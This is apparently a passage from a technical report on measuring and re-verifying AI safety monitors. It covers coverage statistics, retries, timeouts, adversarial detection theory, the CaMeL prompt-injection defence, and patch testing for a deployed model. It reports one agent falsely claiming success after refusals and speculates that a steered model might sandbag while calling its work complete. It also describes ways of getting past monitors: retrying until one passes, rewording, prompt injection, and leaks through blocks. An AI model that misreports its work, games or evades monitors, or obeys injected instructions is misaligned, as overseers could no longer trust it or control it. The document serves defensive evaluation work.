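With a fixed base model, the developer can collect 300 failures once and replay them against every new version of the monitor. As long as the prompt, settings and any earlier filters stay the same, the model fails at the same rate and in the same ways, and the graders have already marked its answers. Testing ten versions then takes 3,000 monitor runs and no new grading.

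The stored failures remain a fair test only if the developer doesn't use them to improve the monitor. A team that trains a classifier on all 300 may get one that recognises those answers but catches no more new failures than before. Using the stored failures to choose between versions can also inflate the measured coverage. Suppose a team builds 20 versions with independent errors, each with a true coverage of 90%. On 300 stored failures, a typical version catches about 270 and the best one about 280. The team would pick that version and report a coverage of 93%, although it is no better than the others.

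A simple remedy is to divide the failures at random into a development set, which the team can use freely, and a sealed set, which somebody else keeps for acceptance tests. Repeated use weakens the sealed set too. If the team submits ten versions and each has a 5% chance of passing when it shouldn't, the chance that at least one passes wrongly could be as high as 50%. To keep the total at 5%, each test can have only a 0.5% chance of passing a version wrongly. To support a claimed miss rate of at most 1%, the monitor must then catch all of about 530 failures instead of 300.

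This calculation works only if the team learns nothing beyond whether each version passed. Once the team sees which answers got past the monitor, it can correct the monitor for exactly those answers, and the sealed set becomes development data. The developer then has to collect new failures from the base model.

### Testing the parts or the whole

Engineers disagree about how far a safety argument can rely on separate measurements of the base system and its monitor. Terrosi and colleagues describe why this approach is attractive for self-driving cars. An engineer measures the monitor's coverage in simulation, then multiplies the share of hazards it misses by the rate at which the driving software creates them. This gives an accident rate with much less testing than a direct measurement would take. The argument would also appear to remain valid after updates to the driving software.

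They call this solution illusory because of what their driving experiment showed, and conclude that engineers must test the whole vehicle enough to show that its accident rate is acceptable. The objection is weaker for a fixed base model, but it still applies to any coverage figure the developer took from a benchmark or another model.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, argue for separate assessment on the grounds that a single statistical model of a whole automated vehicle is usually infeasible and prone to modelling errors. Their method assesses one learned component at a time and divides its working conditions into situations, such as rain at night with little wind. For each situation it estimates how often the component fails and how uncertain that estimate is. With the usual setting for two outcomes, the uncertainty is 2/(n + 2) after n observations, so it falls to 10% after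 18 observations and 0.1% after 1,998. An engineer can therefore see which situations need more testing, which a single average rate would hide.

This helps with the covariance, because the developer can multiply the two failure rates within each situation and then average the products, as in the example with easy and hard requests. Herd and colleagues apply their method only to single components and leave combinations to future work. But requests also vary within a situation. Suppose half of the hard requests are very hard, with failure rates of 18% for the model and 90% for the monitor, and the other half have rates of 2% and 10%. The averages for hard requests are still 10% and 50%, but the true rate at which harm reaches users is 0.82% instead of 0.50%.

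Littlewood and colleagues expect that failures within a class of inputs will usually be positively correlated in this way. They therefore treat a figure built up from classes as a limit on what a developer may claim, because the system is probably no better than that figure and may be worse. They also looked at more detailed models, which follow a system through different operating conditions, and found that estimating all their quantities would usually take at least as much effort as testing the system directly.

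A direct test of the combined system includes the covariance and any faults in the connections between the parts. Suppose the monitor times out on 2% of answers in live use, and the product mistakenly releases them. If the base model fails on 1% of requests, this fault alone lets 2 harmful answers reach users per 10,000 requests. Replaying saved answers outside the product would not reveal the fault.

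Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also favour testing the protected system as a whole by trying to misuse it (*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025). They recommend keeping the testers separate from the people who build the protections, so the two groups are less likely to share blind spots. But they say more research is needed to relate the results of such attacks to overall risk. The 3/n rule doesn't help, because the requests testers invent to break the system are not a random sample.

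One weakness of direct testing is that a result with no harm doesn't show whether the monitor was needed. If 30,000 requests produce no harm, the monitor may have caught 300 harmful answers, or the base model may not have written any. In the second case, the test doesn't show whether the monitor works, and the next change to the system prompt could lead the base model to write harmful answers that the monitor would have to catch.

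For a fixed base model, the developer should ideally run the whole product on a random sample of requests before release and record both the model's original answer and what the user received. This run gives the system's failure rate, the base model's failure rate and the monitor's coverage, and it supplies failures to replay later. When only the monitor changes, replaying those failures is enough to measure the new coverage, with a small live test to check that the product still acts on the monitor's verdicts. The developer should use the direct count for the top claim wherever that count is large enough.

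## Testing the combined system over long sessions and under attack

A failure count from 30,000 separate requests covers only sessions with a single request. Many sessions are much longer, and an *agent*, a model that works through a task by calling tools, may take hundreds of actions before anyone looks at the result. When a monitor blocks something, the model may try something else, and some users will deliberately try again. Tests of the base model alone and replays of saved outputs don't include these reactions, so the developer has to run whole sessions on the full system.

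Safety engineers use STPA, a hazard analysis method, for problems of this kind. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* and point out that a system can become dangerous even when every component behaves as intended.

### After a block

*LEANGUARD* (2026) tested five models as agents behind a guard that can deny their tool calls. When the guard gave no reason, the agents often repeated the denied call. Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions. When the guard explained its denials, it made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions. Explanations also helped agents meet a missing requirement, such as the user's confirmation, and then repeat the call successfully. Across all five models, agents recovered from 9.1% of denied actions with explanations and 5.5% without.

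Whether recovery is good depends on why the monitor blocked the action. An agent that goes back for a confirmation it had skipped is now doing the task properly. But if the agent rewords a fraudulent email until it passes, the monitor's explanation has helped it commit fraud.

The agent may also misreport what happened. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) asked a coding agent to publish a short status report through a channel that accepted only four exact messages. The channel refused all four attempts, two of which contained a secret. After each refusal the agent reported that it had published the message, so a tester who relied on its final statement would have counted four successes. The two harmless attempts failed only because the agent had written a line break in a different notation. When Singh and Srinivasa relaxed the check to accept equivalent notations, two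 new harmless attempts succeeded and two new attacks still failed.

A false block can itself cause harm if it comes in the middle of a task. Suppose an agent changes a customer's flight by cancelling the old ticket and buying a new one, and the monitor wrongly blocks the purchase. Every action that took effect was permissible, yet the customer has no ticket. If the monitor had wrongly blocked the cancellation instead, and the agent had stopped there, the customer would still have the old ticket. Each case counts as one false block, so the test has to examine the session's final state to tell them apart.

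### When the verdict comes late or never

Suppose an agent acts every 2 seconds and its monitor takes 5 seconds to check each action. If the agent doesn't wait, a harmful action takes effect and two more actions follow before the alarm. Waiting for every check would add almost 17 minutes to a task of 200 actions. Many developers will want a compromise in which the agent waits only before irreversible actions, such as payments and deletions, and the monitor checks the rest afterwards. Zheng and colleagues add that some properties take too long to evaluate while the system runs, and others depend on future behaviour or on information the monitor lacks. In those cases the monitor checks an approximation, and developers can find out how much harm it misses only by testing the whole system.

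The developer also has to decide what happens when no verdict arrives. In another experiment, Singh and Srinivasa used a guard that passes some tool calls to a language model acting as judge. Of the 18 calls that reached the judge, 12 got no verdict because the judge first used up its limit of 256 tokens, and the system blocked them. When Singh and Srinivasa replayed the calls with a limit of 2,048 tokens, the judge's verdict was to block all 18. A system that allowed calls when the judge failed to return a verdict would have let through 12 calls that the judge would have blocked with the higher limit.

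The average timeout rate is therefore a poor guide to how many harmful answers reach users. In the earlier example, timeouts on 2% of answers let 2 harmful answers through per 10,000 requests, but that figure holds only if every answer is equally likely to time out. If harmful answers take longer to judge and 20% of them time out, 20 get through, even though the overall timeout rate is still 2%.

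Blocking on an error is safer here, but it can leave the test without a result. Singh and Srinivasa didn't score the 12 runs in which the judge failed. With the guard alone, 4 of the 8 attack runs they could score ended in harm. If the four unscored attack runs had also ended in harm, the count would be 8 of 12. A developer should report both figures, since the runs in which a monitor fails may differ from the others.

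### Three systems on the same tasks

To separate the effects of the wrapper from those of the models, the developer can give the same tasks to the base model alone, the fallback alone and the wrapped system. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose whole tasks, including harmless ones, harmful ones and harmless ones that contain an attack. For conversations, write rules for how the simulated user responds to a refusal.
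2. Run every task on all three systems from the same starting state, with the same tools and time limit. The base model has no protection in this test, so it needs an isolated copy of the environment with invented data.
3. Score what happened: the files that changed, the messages that arrived and the text the user could read. The graders shouldn't know which system produced the result.
4. Save every block, retry, timeout and switch to the fallback, so that someone can trace each harmful result to its cause.
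5. Compare the results task by task, and repeat the tasks on which the systems differ.

Here is an invented result for 1,000 tasks:

| Which model did harm when run alone | Tasks | Harm in the wrapped system |
|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 36 | 8 |
| Fallback only | 8 | 2 |
| Both | 4 | 3 |
| Neither | 952 | 3 |

The base model did harm in 40 tasks, the fallback (an older model) in 12 and the wrapped system in 16. The wrapper cut the base model's harmful results by more than half, but shipping the fallback alone would have led to slightly fewer. The case for the wrapped system depends on how many tasks each one completes. If the base model completes 800, the fallback 600 and the wrapped system 760, the 160 tasks gained over the fallback may justify four more harmful results, depending on how serious the harm is.

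The last row deserves the most attention. For a single request, the wrapped system's harm can't exceed the base model's harm plus any the fallback adds, but that limit doesn't hold for a session in which a block changes everything that follows. The fallback may take over halfway through and continue a plan that it would never have started. The three cases could be due to chance, so the developer should run each of those tasks another 20 times. If the base model and the fallback cause no harm in any of their runs and the wrapped system causes harm in 6 of its 20, the wrapper is the likely cause.

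*LEANGUARD* shows that chance differences between runs can look like an effect of the guard's explanations. One model completed 75.9% of tasks when the guard gave no reasons for denials and 71.2% when it did. The model completed 43 tasks only without explanations, but in 35 of these the guard denied nothing during the run with explanations, so explanations could not have caused the failure.

It also helps to compare the monitor's verdicts on isolated actions with its verdicts during a session. *OSGuard* (2026) uses the same guard on single prepared actions and on complete computer tasks. If coverage is high on the prepared actions but low in the complete tasks, the developer should look for the cause in what the agent does after a block or in the information the guard receives.

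Singh and Srinivasa's main experiment gives a real example of harm that appears only when components are combined. Their agent worked in a sandbox without network access and couldn't upload the reports some tasks required, so a program outside the sandbox delivered any request the guard had approved. The guard checked each request's destination but not its contents. Some of the files the agent read contained planted instructions to leak a secret or change a protected file.

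| Configuration | Attack runs with harm, of 36 | Harmless runs completed, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 12 | 24 |
| Guard only | 6 | 24 |
| Sandbox only | 0 | 12 |
| Guard, sandbox and outside delivery | 4 | 24 |
| The same, with a check on contents | 2 | 24 |

The sandbox alone prevented all the harm but also blocked half of the harmless work. Adding the guard and the delivery program restored that work but brought back four leaks. This is consistent with the principle that withholding output can't add harm, because the delivery program also sends messages that the sandbox would have stopped. The experiment was small, with one local model and two runs of each task, so the counts illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

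Singh and Srinivasa measured harm from the files and the receiving server's records rather than from the controls' reports. Even so, in a related test their scoring program found only five of eight leaks of encoded secrets. They discovered the other three when they decoded the messages later. A monitor and a scoring program that look for the same forms of a secret will miss the same leaks, so someone should read a sample of the results that the program marks as safe.

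### The arithmetic of trying again

Some products respond to a block by asking the model for another output. Suppose that on one request the base model's output is harmful half the time, and that the monitor misses 10% of harmful outputs and blocks 2% of harmless ones. A single try can end in three ways:

- The user gets a harmful output: 0.5 × 0.10 = 5%.
- The user gets a harmless output: 0.5 × 0.98 = 49%.
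- The monitor blocks the output: the remaining 46%.

If the product refuses after a block, harm reaches the user in 5% of cases. If it keeps trying until something passes, every case ends in an output, and the harmful share is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.49) = 9.3%. The monitor's coverage is still 90%, but harm nearly doubles because each block leads to another attempt, which may produce harm that the monitor misses, instead of a refusal. Retrying also benefits the user, who gets a harmless output 90.7% of the time instead of 49%.

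The result is much worse on a request for which every output is harmful, because retrying until one passes always delivers harm.

| After a block | Harm delivered if half of outputs are harmful | Harm delivered if all outputs are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Retry at most twice | 8.4% | 27.1% |
| Retry until something passes | 9.3% | 100% |

A limit on retries therefore matters most for the worst requests. *OSGuard* allows two retries at each step of a task. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the guard permanently blocks an agent that uses up its retries and sends the full history to a person. A per-step limit still allows many tries in a long task. If an agent proposes only harmful actions at ten steps, with three tries at each, at least one action gets through 96% of the time. A limit for the whole session would prevent this.

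A person who wants the harmful output will also carry on after getting a harmless one. Twenty independent tries at 5% each give a 64% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The assumption of independence matters here. Suppose instead that the monitor misses every harmful output on one request in ten and catches them all on the other nine. A single try on a randomly chosen request still succeeds 5% of the time, but twenty tries at the same request succeed only about 10% of the time, because repeated tries never succeed on nine requests in ten. The single-try rate is the same in both cases, so the developer has to repeat requests in the test to find out which case is closer to the truth. An attacker who can reword the request may find a version that the monitor misses, so the chance of success rises again.

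These figures also show why the chat product's limit of 1 in 500 is of little use for estimating the risk from persistent users. If each of 300 requests had an independent 1-in-500 chance of producing a usable answer, the person sending them would get at least one 45% of the time.

One defence is to count blocks for each account. In the example with a 5% success rate, suspending the account after the third block would cut the attacker's chance of success from 64% to at most 27%. However, a harmless user who sends 100 requests, each with a 2% chance of being wrongly blocked, has a 32% chance of reaching three blocks. An attacker can also open another account. Having someone review the account before suspending it would be better, though that takes staff.

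### Why coverage says little about a determined attacker

Coverage depends on the mix of failures in the sample, and an attacker has no reason to follow that mix. An attacker who finds the type of failure that the monitor stops least often can use it every time. Coverage against that attacker is the rate at which the monitor stops that one type, however rare it was in the test.

The test sample may not include the type of failure that the monitor misses. Suppose the monitor misses every failure of one type, which makes up 1 in 1,000 of the base model's ordinary failures. A sample of 300 failures has only a 26% chance of including any of that type, so the monitor can easily pass the acceptance test with a perfect score. This hardly matters for ordinary users, because it lowers coverage by a tenth of a percentage point, but an attacker who discovers the weakness can get past the monitor every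 time.

The content check in Singh and Srinivasa's experiment had the same weakness. It stopped every leak in a pilot study with 14 attack runs. In the larger set, one task leaked the secret in a slightly different form, and the check missed it in both runs. The check also failed both times in a further test with another form. None of these attacks came from a search for weaknesses in the check. An *adaptive* attacker, who studies a defence and designs attacks for it, would presumably do better.

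### Tramèr's reduction

Research on image classifiers gives a theoretical reason to doubt high detection figures. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Classifiers that resist such changes have proved very hard to build, so many researchers have tried to detect the altered inputs and reject them instead. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting these inputs is not much easier than classifying them correctly, at least when computing time is unlimited.

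Let ε be the largest distance by which an attacker can alter an input. A classifier is robust on an input x if it correctly labels every input within distance ε of x. A detector, which can also reject inputs, is robust on x if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every other input within that distance.

From a detector that is robust at distance ε, Tramèr builds a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered input z, it works in two steps:

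1. Run the detector on z. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects z, search everything within ε/2 of z for an input that the detector accepts, and use the label of that input.

Suppose the attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to produce z. The detector accepts x, which is within ε/2 of z, so the search will find an accepted input. Any input it finds is within ε/2 of z and therefore within ε of x. A robust detector never accepts and mislabels an input that close to x, so the label is correct. The new classifier is therefore robust at distance ε/2 on every input where the detector is robust at distance ε.

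Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The right to reject is thus worth a factor of two in distance. (Error-correcting codes have the same property: a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.)

This gives a check on published claims. One detector for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, was reported to have 75% accuracy against changes of size 2.9. If that were true, a classifier could reach 75% against changes half that size, 1.45, where the best known classifier managed 30%. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. This was mainly because most of the researchers had tested their detectors on a fixed set of attacks and then assumed the results held for all attacks. A developer makes the same mistake by using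 the share of stored failures that a monitor catches to support a claim about attackers.

The theorem has limits, and some of them matter for language models:

- It doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible, only that it would imply robust classification by a slow method.
- The search in step 2 is intractable for a neural network. A fast detector could exist without any fast classifier. Tramèr still finds the 12 claims surprising, because the evidence suggests that shortage of data, more than shortage of computing, limits robust classifiers.
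- The proof needs a true distance, in which the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour. Tramèr notes that the usual measure for stickers placed on an image fails this condition. For text one could count edits, but an attacker can rewrite a whole request, and no such count captures whether two requests have the same purpose.
- It concerns altered inputs. An output monitor also sees what the base model wrote, which may reveal the harm even if the request was disguised.

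Given the reduction, letting a monitor answer "unknown" when it can't judge an input probably won't protect it against someone who searches for mistakes if its ordinary verdicts are easy to fool. The answer is still useful for unfamiliar languages. Tramèr's result also extends an earlier proof to detectors. That proof showed that, for certain classification tasks, high accuracy on ordinary inputs rules out high accuracy under attack.

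### CaMeL: a guarantee from the design

For some attacks the developer can avoid relying on a learned monitor. One such attack is *prompt injection*, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, limits what such instructions can do by changing the structure around the model and leaving the weights alone. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe it in *CaMeLoT*, the design uses two language models and an interpreter, the program that carries out the steps:

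1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls. It never sees the untrusted material.
2. The interpreter runs the program. When it needs something from an email or web page, a quarantined model reads the text and returns a value. The quarantined model has no tools.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

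Suppose a user asks the agent to send meeting notes to the person named at the top. An instruction hidden in the notes can't add a second email, because the program was complete before either model read them. It could still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address, so a policy has to check whether the recipient may see the notes.

#### How many tasks it completes

The base model's success rate as an ordinary agent doesn't apply to CaMeL, because the privileged model has to plan without seeing the data. According to Singh and Srinivasa, CaMeL completes 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with and without injections, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Tallam and Miller (2025) put CaMeL's completion rate at 67% in *Operationalizing CaMeL*.

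Other researchers have found a much larger drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's published code on AgentDojo through an adapter. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the system completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halves the number of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completes. The policies protect the data, so a success rate measured without them applies to a system with a weaker guarantee.

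In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested multi-agent systems without policies. On 112 industrial tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They also had to add a description of each tool's output format, because the privileged model must write code for results it hasn't seen. Set-up differences like this one may explain part of the gap between the published figures. A developer should measure task success with the intended model, tools and policies.

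#### What the guarantee assumes

CaMeL treats the user's request, the system prompt and the output of some tools as trusted. It therefore protects users from third parties but does not protect the public from a user, such as someone who asks how to make a nerve agent.

Some tasks don't fit the design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that if a task's steps are in untrusted material, as when a user says "follow the instructions in this email", the privileged model can't write the program without reading them. CaMeL also doesn't check what the agent tells the user. Tallam and Miller note that a summary may repeat a malicious instruction from a document, and a person may then act on it.

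The guarantee also depends on the interpreter. Garby and colleagues observe that nobody has proved CaMeL's information tracking sound, and they show that it can miss what a program reveals by skipping a step. When a policy blocks a run, the block itself can reveal a little about secret data. A single leak would be minor, but the code around the interpreter retries after a failure and doesn't track what the retries reveal, so small leaks can add up to the whole secret even though the monitor's rules stay the same.

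A multi-agent system can be vulnerable even when each agent is protected. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that text one agent had correctly handled as untrusted data could reach the next agent as part of its instructions, which that agent trusted. They proved that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more agents has this problem if even one tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the interpreter enforces the separation. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the remedy.

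The average of 12.9% comes mostly from two older models. Without any CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the GPT-5.5 result doesn't establish immunity, because it may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and adaptive attackers in large tests have succeeded against every frontier model. A zero success rate with the remedy in place is stronger evidence, since the design explains why those attacks fail.

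CaMeL can also stop a task late. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates a security alert and may then disconnect a computer, which requires approval. If the plan has no approval step, CaMeL detects the omission only when the agent tries to disconnect the computer, after all the analysis. Their extension translates the program into a model of its possible runs and checks the rules before the first tool call. If a rule fails, the privileged model gets a description of the offending run and can repair the plan. The extension can also check that something will eventually happen, such as every open ticket being closed, which a policy on individual calls can't express. Because it simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

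### Wording a claim about attackers

When software enforces a rule, the developer can assume that the model will try to break it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests its enforcement layer by inserting a known harmful tool call into the agent's run after the first legitimate one, as if an attacker had taken full control of the model. The result does not depend on the model's own caution, so it should remain valid when the base model or system prompt changes, as long as the enforcement layer and the tools stay the same. The developer can then claim that, barring software faults, the agent cannot send money to an unapproved account, whatever it tries.

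A developer can't make such a claim for a learned monitor. The developer can run the same kind of test with scripted harmful outputs, but the result applies only to those scripts, and an attacker can look for others. The developer can instead state what a particular group of testers achieved. The claim needs to include the testers' skills, their access, what they knew about the monitor, how long they worked, how many tries and accounts they had, and what counted as success. For the chat product, the developer might claim that ten chemists and security specialists, with ordinary web accounts, a description of the monitors and 40 hours each, got no answer that scored 3 or higher on marking scheme S.

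The ten testers may have sent 30,000 requests between them, but each tester's requests build on earlier ones, so the sample size for estimating how many attackers would succeed is closer to ten. If the testers were a random sample of the attackers the developer worries about, the failure of all ten would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of those attackers would succeed with the same resources. Real testers are not a random sample, and attackers may have more than 40 hours.

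If one attacker in 1,000 finds a reliable way past the monitor and publishes it, the other 999 can use it without searching. The developer should therefore state in the claim how quickly it will respond to a reported bypass, and should repeat the attack test whenever the monitor, the fallback or the retry rule changes.

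## Adding and changing patches without losing the evidence

Such changes come quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and within two days had replaced one of its safeguards with a different design. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new cybersecurity classifier on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a less strict biology classifier on 7 August. By then the fallback for blocked biology requests had also changed from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5. A developer who restarted all testing after each change would never finish, but the launch results alone would soon be out of date.

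### From a change to a list of tests

Every patch needs the same short procedure, even if it is only one line in a prompt:

1. Compare the old and new configuration records, and note whether the patch acts on the model's input, inside its computation or on its output.
2. List every result in the assurance case that assumed the old state, including results for later components, such as a monitor that reads text the patch alters.
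3. Replay saved traffic and saved tests to find out which of them the patch would have affected.
4. Rerun the tests on the list, and use new examples to test the behaviour that prompted the patch.
5. Record every surface on which the patch is active, the date, and how to remove it.

In *SAGE*, Eslamimehr (2026) proposes a signed manifest for each release that links its tests, unresolved findings, thresholds, monitoring, rollback plan, approval and expiry date. An expiry date is particularly useful for a patch, because someone must then decide whether to keep a temporary correction.

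The third step saves the most work. If a new filter would never have triggered during a saved run, the run would have gone the same way with the filter on, apart from any delay, so its result still counts. Andon Labs, which tests models by having them manage a simulated vending business, applied the same reasoning to Fable 5. According to thezvi, Andon Labs' tests never triggered the model's filters, so the company treated the findings as applying to the underlying model too.

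Replay also gives a limit on how far a filter can move an average. A filter that acts on a share *s* of requests can change any per-request rate by at most *s*. For example, if the product gives useful answers to 95% of requests and a new filter triggers on 0.2% of saved traffic, the product will still give useful answers to at least 94.8%. For per-session rates, *s* is the share of sessions in which the filter triggers at least once.

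The share of traffic a safeguard affects has to be measured among the users the claim covers, because a filter that rarely affects ordinary users can affect nearly everything a specialist does. Anthropic estimated that its original safeguard against frontier AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to thezvi. But on ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, Anthropic reports that Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes.

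None of this works for an edited system prompt, because saved answers can't show what the model would have written under the new one.

### A new filter after a reported failure

Suppose a user of the invented chat product reports that it explained how to make a nerve agent in code comments. In the original test of 5,000 requests, the base model wrote 100 usable answers and the monitor missed 4 of them, all in unusual formats like this one. The developer studies the report and those 4 answers, then writes a filter that extracts the comments from any code and scores them separately. The filter runs alongside the existing monitor, uses the same fixed refusal, and is active only in the web app.

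| Claim | Status after the patch | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The base model writes usable answers to 100 of 5,000 requests | Survives | Nothing, because the filter acts after the model has written |
| The existing monitor stops 96 of 100 usable answers | Survives | Check that the monitor still receives the whole answer |
| Fewer than 1 in 500 web-app requests get a usable answer | Survives as an upper limit | Run a short live test to check that the filter can't disable or delay the monitor |
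| Any claim about the programming interface | Unchanged | Record that the reported weakness remains there |
| The filter stops answers hidden in code | New claim | Collect new failures of this kind |
| The product blocks at most 2% of harmless requests | Needs retesting | Replay ordinary traffic, and count code and each language separately |
| Benchmark scores | Need correcting | Replay saved answers, above all on coding benchmarks |
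| Speed and behaviour over long sessions | Need retesting | Run whole sessions, because blocks change later inputs |
| Ten specialists failed to get a usable answer | Describes the old version only | Repeat the attack, starting with variants of the reported method |

The developer needs 5,000 fresh requests with no failures to support the stronger claim of a failure rate below 3/5,000, or 1 in 1,667. Replaying the original 5,000 requests cannot support it, even if no usable answer gets through, because the developer wrote the filter after seeing the 4 missed answers.

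Testing the filter itself takes less work. The developer can ask the base model for answers in code until it has written 150 usable ones. If the existing monitor misses 40% of these, as it did in the original test, 60 remain for the filter to catch. If the filter catches all 60, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of the coded answers that get past the monitor.

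Researchers at Amazon reported prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. In response, Anthropic trained its June classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, so claims about other techniques need separate tests.

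Anthropic also checked whether the report refuted its existing claim that Fable 5 gives attackers no unique capabilities. Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit. This was the right check, though Anthropic had a strong interest in the answer because it had suspended the product. The check applies only to what the researchers had obtained so far.

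A developer can't expect each added filter to help as much as the last. Eslamimehr derives a limit on the benefit of adding filters that fail independently except when a common weakness defeats them all. Suppose 1% of harmful answers are in a language that none of the filters can handle, and that three filters each miss 5% of the rest independently. Together they miss 1.012% of harmful answers. A fourth such filter reduces this only to 1.001%, whereas training one of the filters on the missing language could remove most of the remaining misses.

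### Making a monitor less strict

When a patch blocks less, the old limit on harm no longer holds, because the new version may pass harmful answers that the old one stopped. The old figure for useful answers is still a lower limit if the new version blocks nothing that the old one allowed. A retrained classifier usually also blocks some answers that the old one allowed, so the developer has to check for both kinds of change.

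For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define forbidden biology content, generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would still generally trigger on harmful content and on research that could be used for good or harm. The base model's test results provide little assurance here, because Anthropic believes the model without safeguards could give a malicious user significant help.

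The most important evidence concerns the requests that the old classifier blocked and the new one allows. A developer can find them by running both versions on the same saved traffic, then grade a random sample of the model's answers. If none of 3,000 sampled answers is harmful, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the newly allowed answers are harmful. These requests come from ordinary users, so the developer still needs to test separately for attacks.

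The change of fallback is easier to overlook, because an instruction to use the "most recent" model can change the wrapped system without anyone editing Fable 5's settings. At launch, Anthropic promised a fallback to the most recent Opus model and concluded that Fable 5 gave no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8. On 24 July it released Opus 5, which it calls an upgrade to Opus 4.8. The configuration record therefore has to name the fallback's exact version, and any claim based on the old fallback needs results for the new one.

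### A prompt change on one surface

The prompt update that corrected most of Fable 5's regressions on suicide and self-harm applies only on Claude.ai. In Anthropic's tests with simulated users, Fable 5 responded appropriately throughout the conversation 96% of the time (±6 percentage points) on Claude.ai and 58% of the time (±14) through the API with no system prompt.

The 96% supports a claim about people who use Claude.ai with that prompt, and the 58% supports one about people who use the model through the programming interface with no prompt. Many people will use another company's app with its own prompt, and neither figure applies to them. Their rate could be below 58%, since a prompt that tells the model to play a devoted friend could make it respond worse. Anthropic encourages outside developers to add comparable safeguards, but each developer has to test the result.

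The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the update, because it tests the whole Claude.ai prompt against no prompt. To measure that effect, a tester would have to run the old and new prompts on the same conversations. Anthropic's reviewers found that the update made the model less likely to suggest substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker, or to give users a diagnosis they hadn't mentioned. But the prompt had less effect on the model's tendency to validate self-harm as a way of coping. A claim about that behaviour needs its own figure, because an overall score of 96% can hide how often it occurs.

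A system prompt affects every request, including those unrelated to the patch. Across 16 policy areas and seven languages, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless but sensitive requests without a system prompt and 0.49% on Claude.ai. Both rates are low, but a developer who used the first to estimate refusals on Claude.ai would understate them by a factor of about 50.

Testers should also check everything the user can read. In a few child-safety tests, Anthropic found that the summary of the model's reasoning revealed sensitive text that the final answer had correctly withheld. The Claude.ai prompt largely resolved this for Fable 5 on Claude.ai. Elsewhere, a filter that checks only the final answer would miss these leaks.

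### Steering replaced by rerouting

The hidden safeguard that Anthropic replaced in June could have used adapters as well as prompt changes and steering. Its original wording, quoted by Willison (2026), named *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, a family of methods that includes adapters. The replacement, a visible switch to an older model, was also meant to limit help with building frontier AI models, and the original weights stayed the same.

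Steering and adapters change the base model's computation, so the first design needs evidence about a model that the earlier work didn't test. Its developer would have to show that the model is worse at building AI models and that the effect doesn't spread to ordinary programming. The developer would also have to test honesty with particular care, since a model that gives deliberately weakened help may also describe its work as complete. The developer must run these tests at every steering strength in use and repeat them after each adjustment.

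Much of the existing evidence still applies with the second design. Anthropic's analysis of alignment risk treats Fable 5's behaviour as a mixture of two models, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, and relies on the earlier report for Opus 4.8. A steered model is neither of these, so the same argument doesn't apply to it. Anthropic accordingly described the footnote it had deleted, on alignment under the old safeguard, as no longer relevant.

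The new design still needs its own tests. The developer has to measure how often the classifier catches the forbidden work, how often it blocks other work, and how the older model handles the requests sent to it. The developer also has to test switching models mid-task, because on ExploitBench the cybersecurity classifiers flagged an episode after an average of 27 turns, by which time the stronger model had already done part of the work.

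The old estimate of affected traffic no longer applies either. Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so the classifier has to cover a wider range of requests. The company told Fortune (2026) to expect more false positives. The developer should still keep the old results and settings in case someone complains about an answer given while the old design was active.

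### Transfer assurance

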